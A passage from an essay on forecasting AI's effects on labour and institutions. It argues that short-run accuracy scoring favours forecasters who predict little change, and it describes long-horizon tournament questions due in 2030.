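Slow changes are also hard to score early. Suppose one panelist expects AI to lower the labour share by 0.2 points a year and another expects no effect. After a year their forecasts differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised a single quarter's figure in 2026. After 20 years they differ by four points. Short-run scoring can't separate the two, and it will tend to favour whoever predicts little change. The simple algorithms in the 2022 tournament did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities. Karger, Atanasov and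 Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the wider difficulty as "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Near-term accuracy is therefore a fair reason to ignore people who do badly at everything, but a poor way to choose between competent forecasters who disagree about institutions. A better test would use social indicators over five to eight years, long enough for a trend to show. The tournament has some questions of this kind, and the next group comes due in 2030. One is about labour force participation in OECD countries, which a gradual loss of work would affect. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1 percent chance and the median domain expert 9 percent, though only five domain experts answered.
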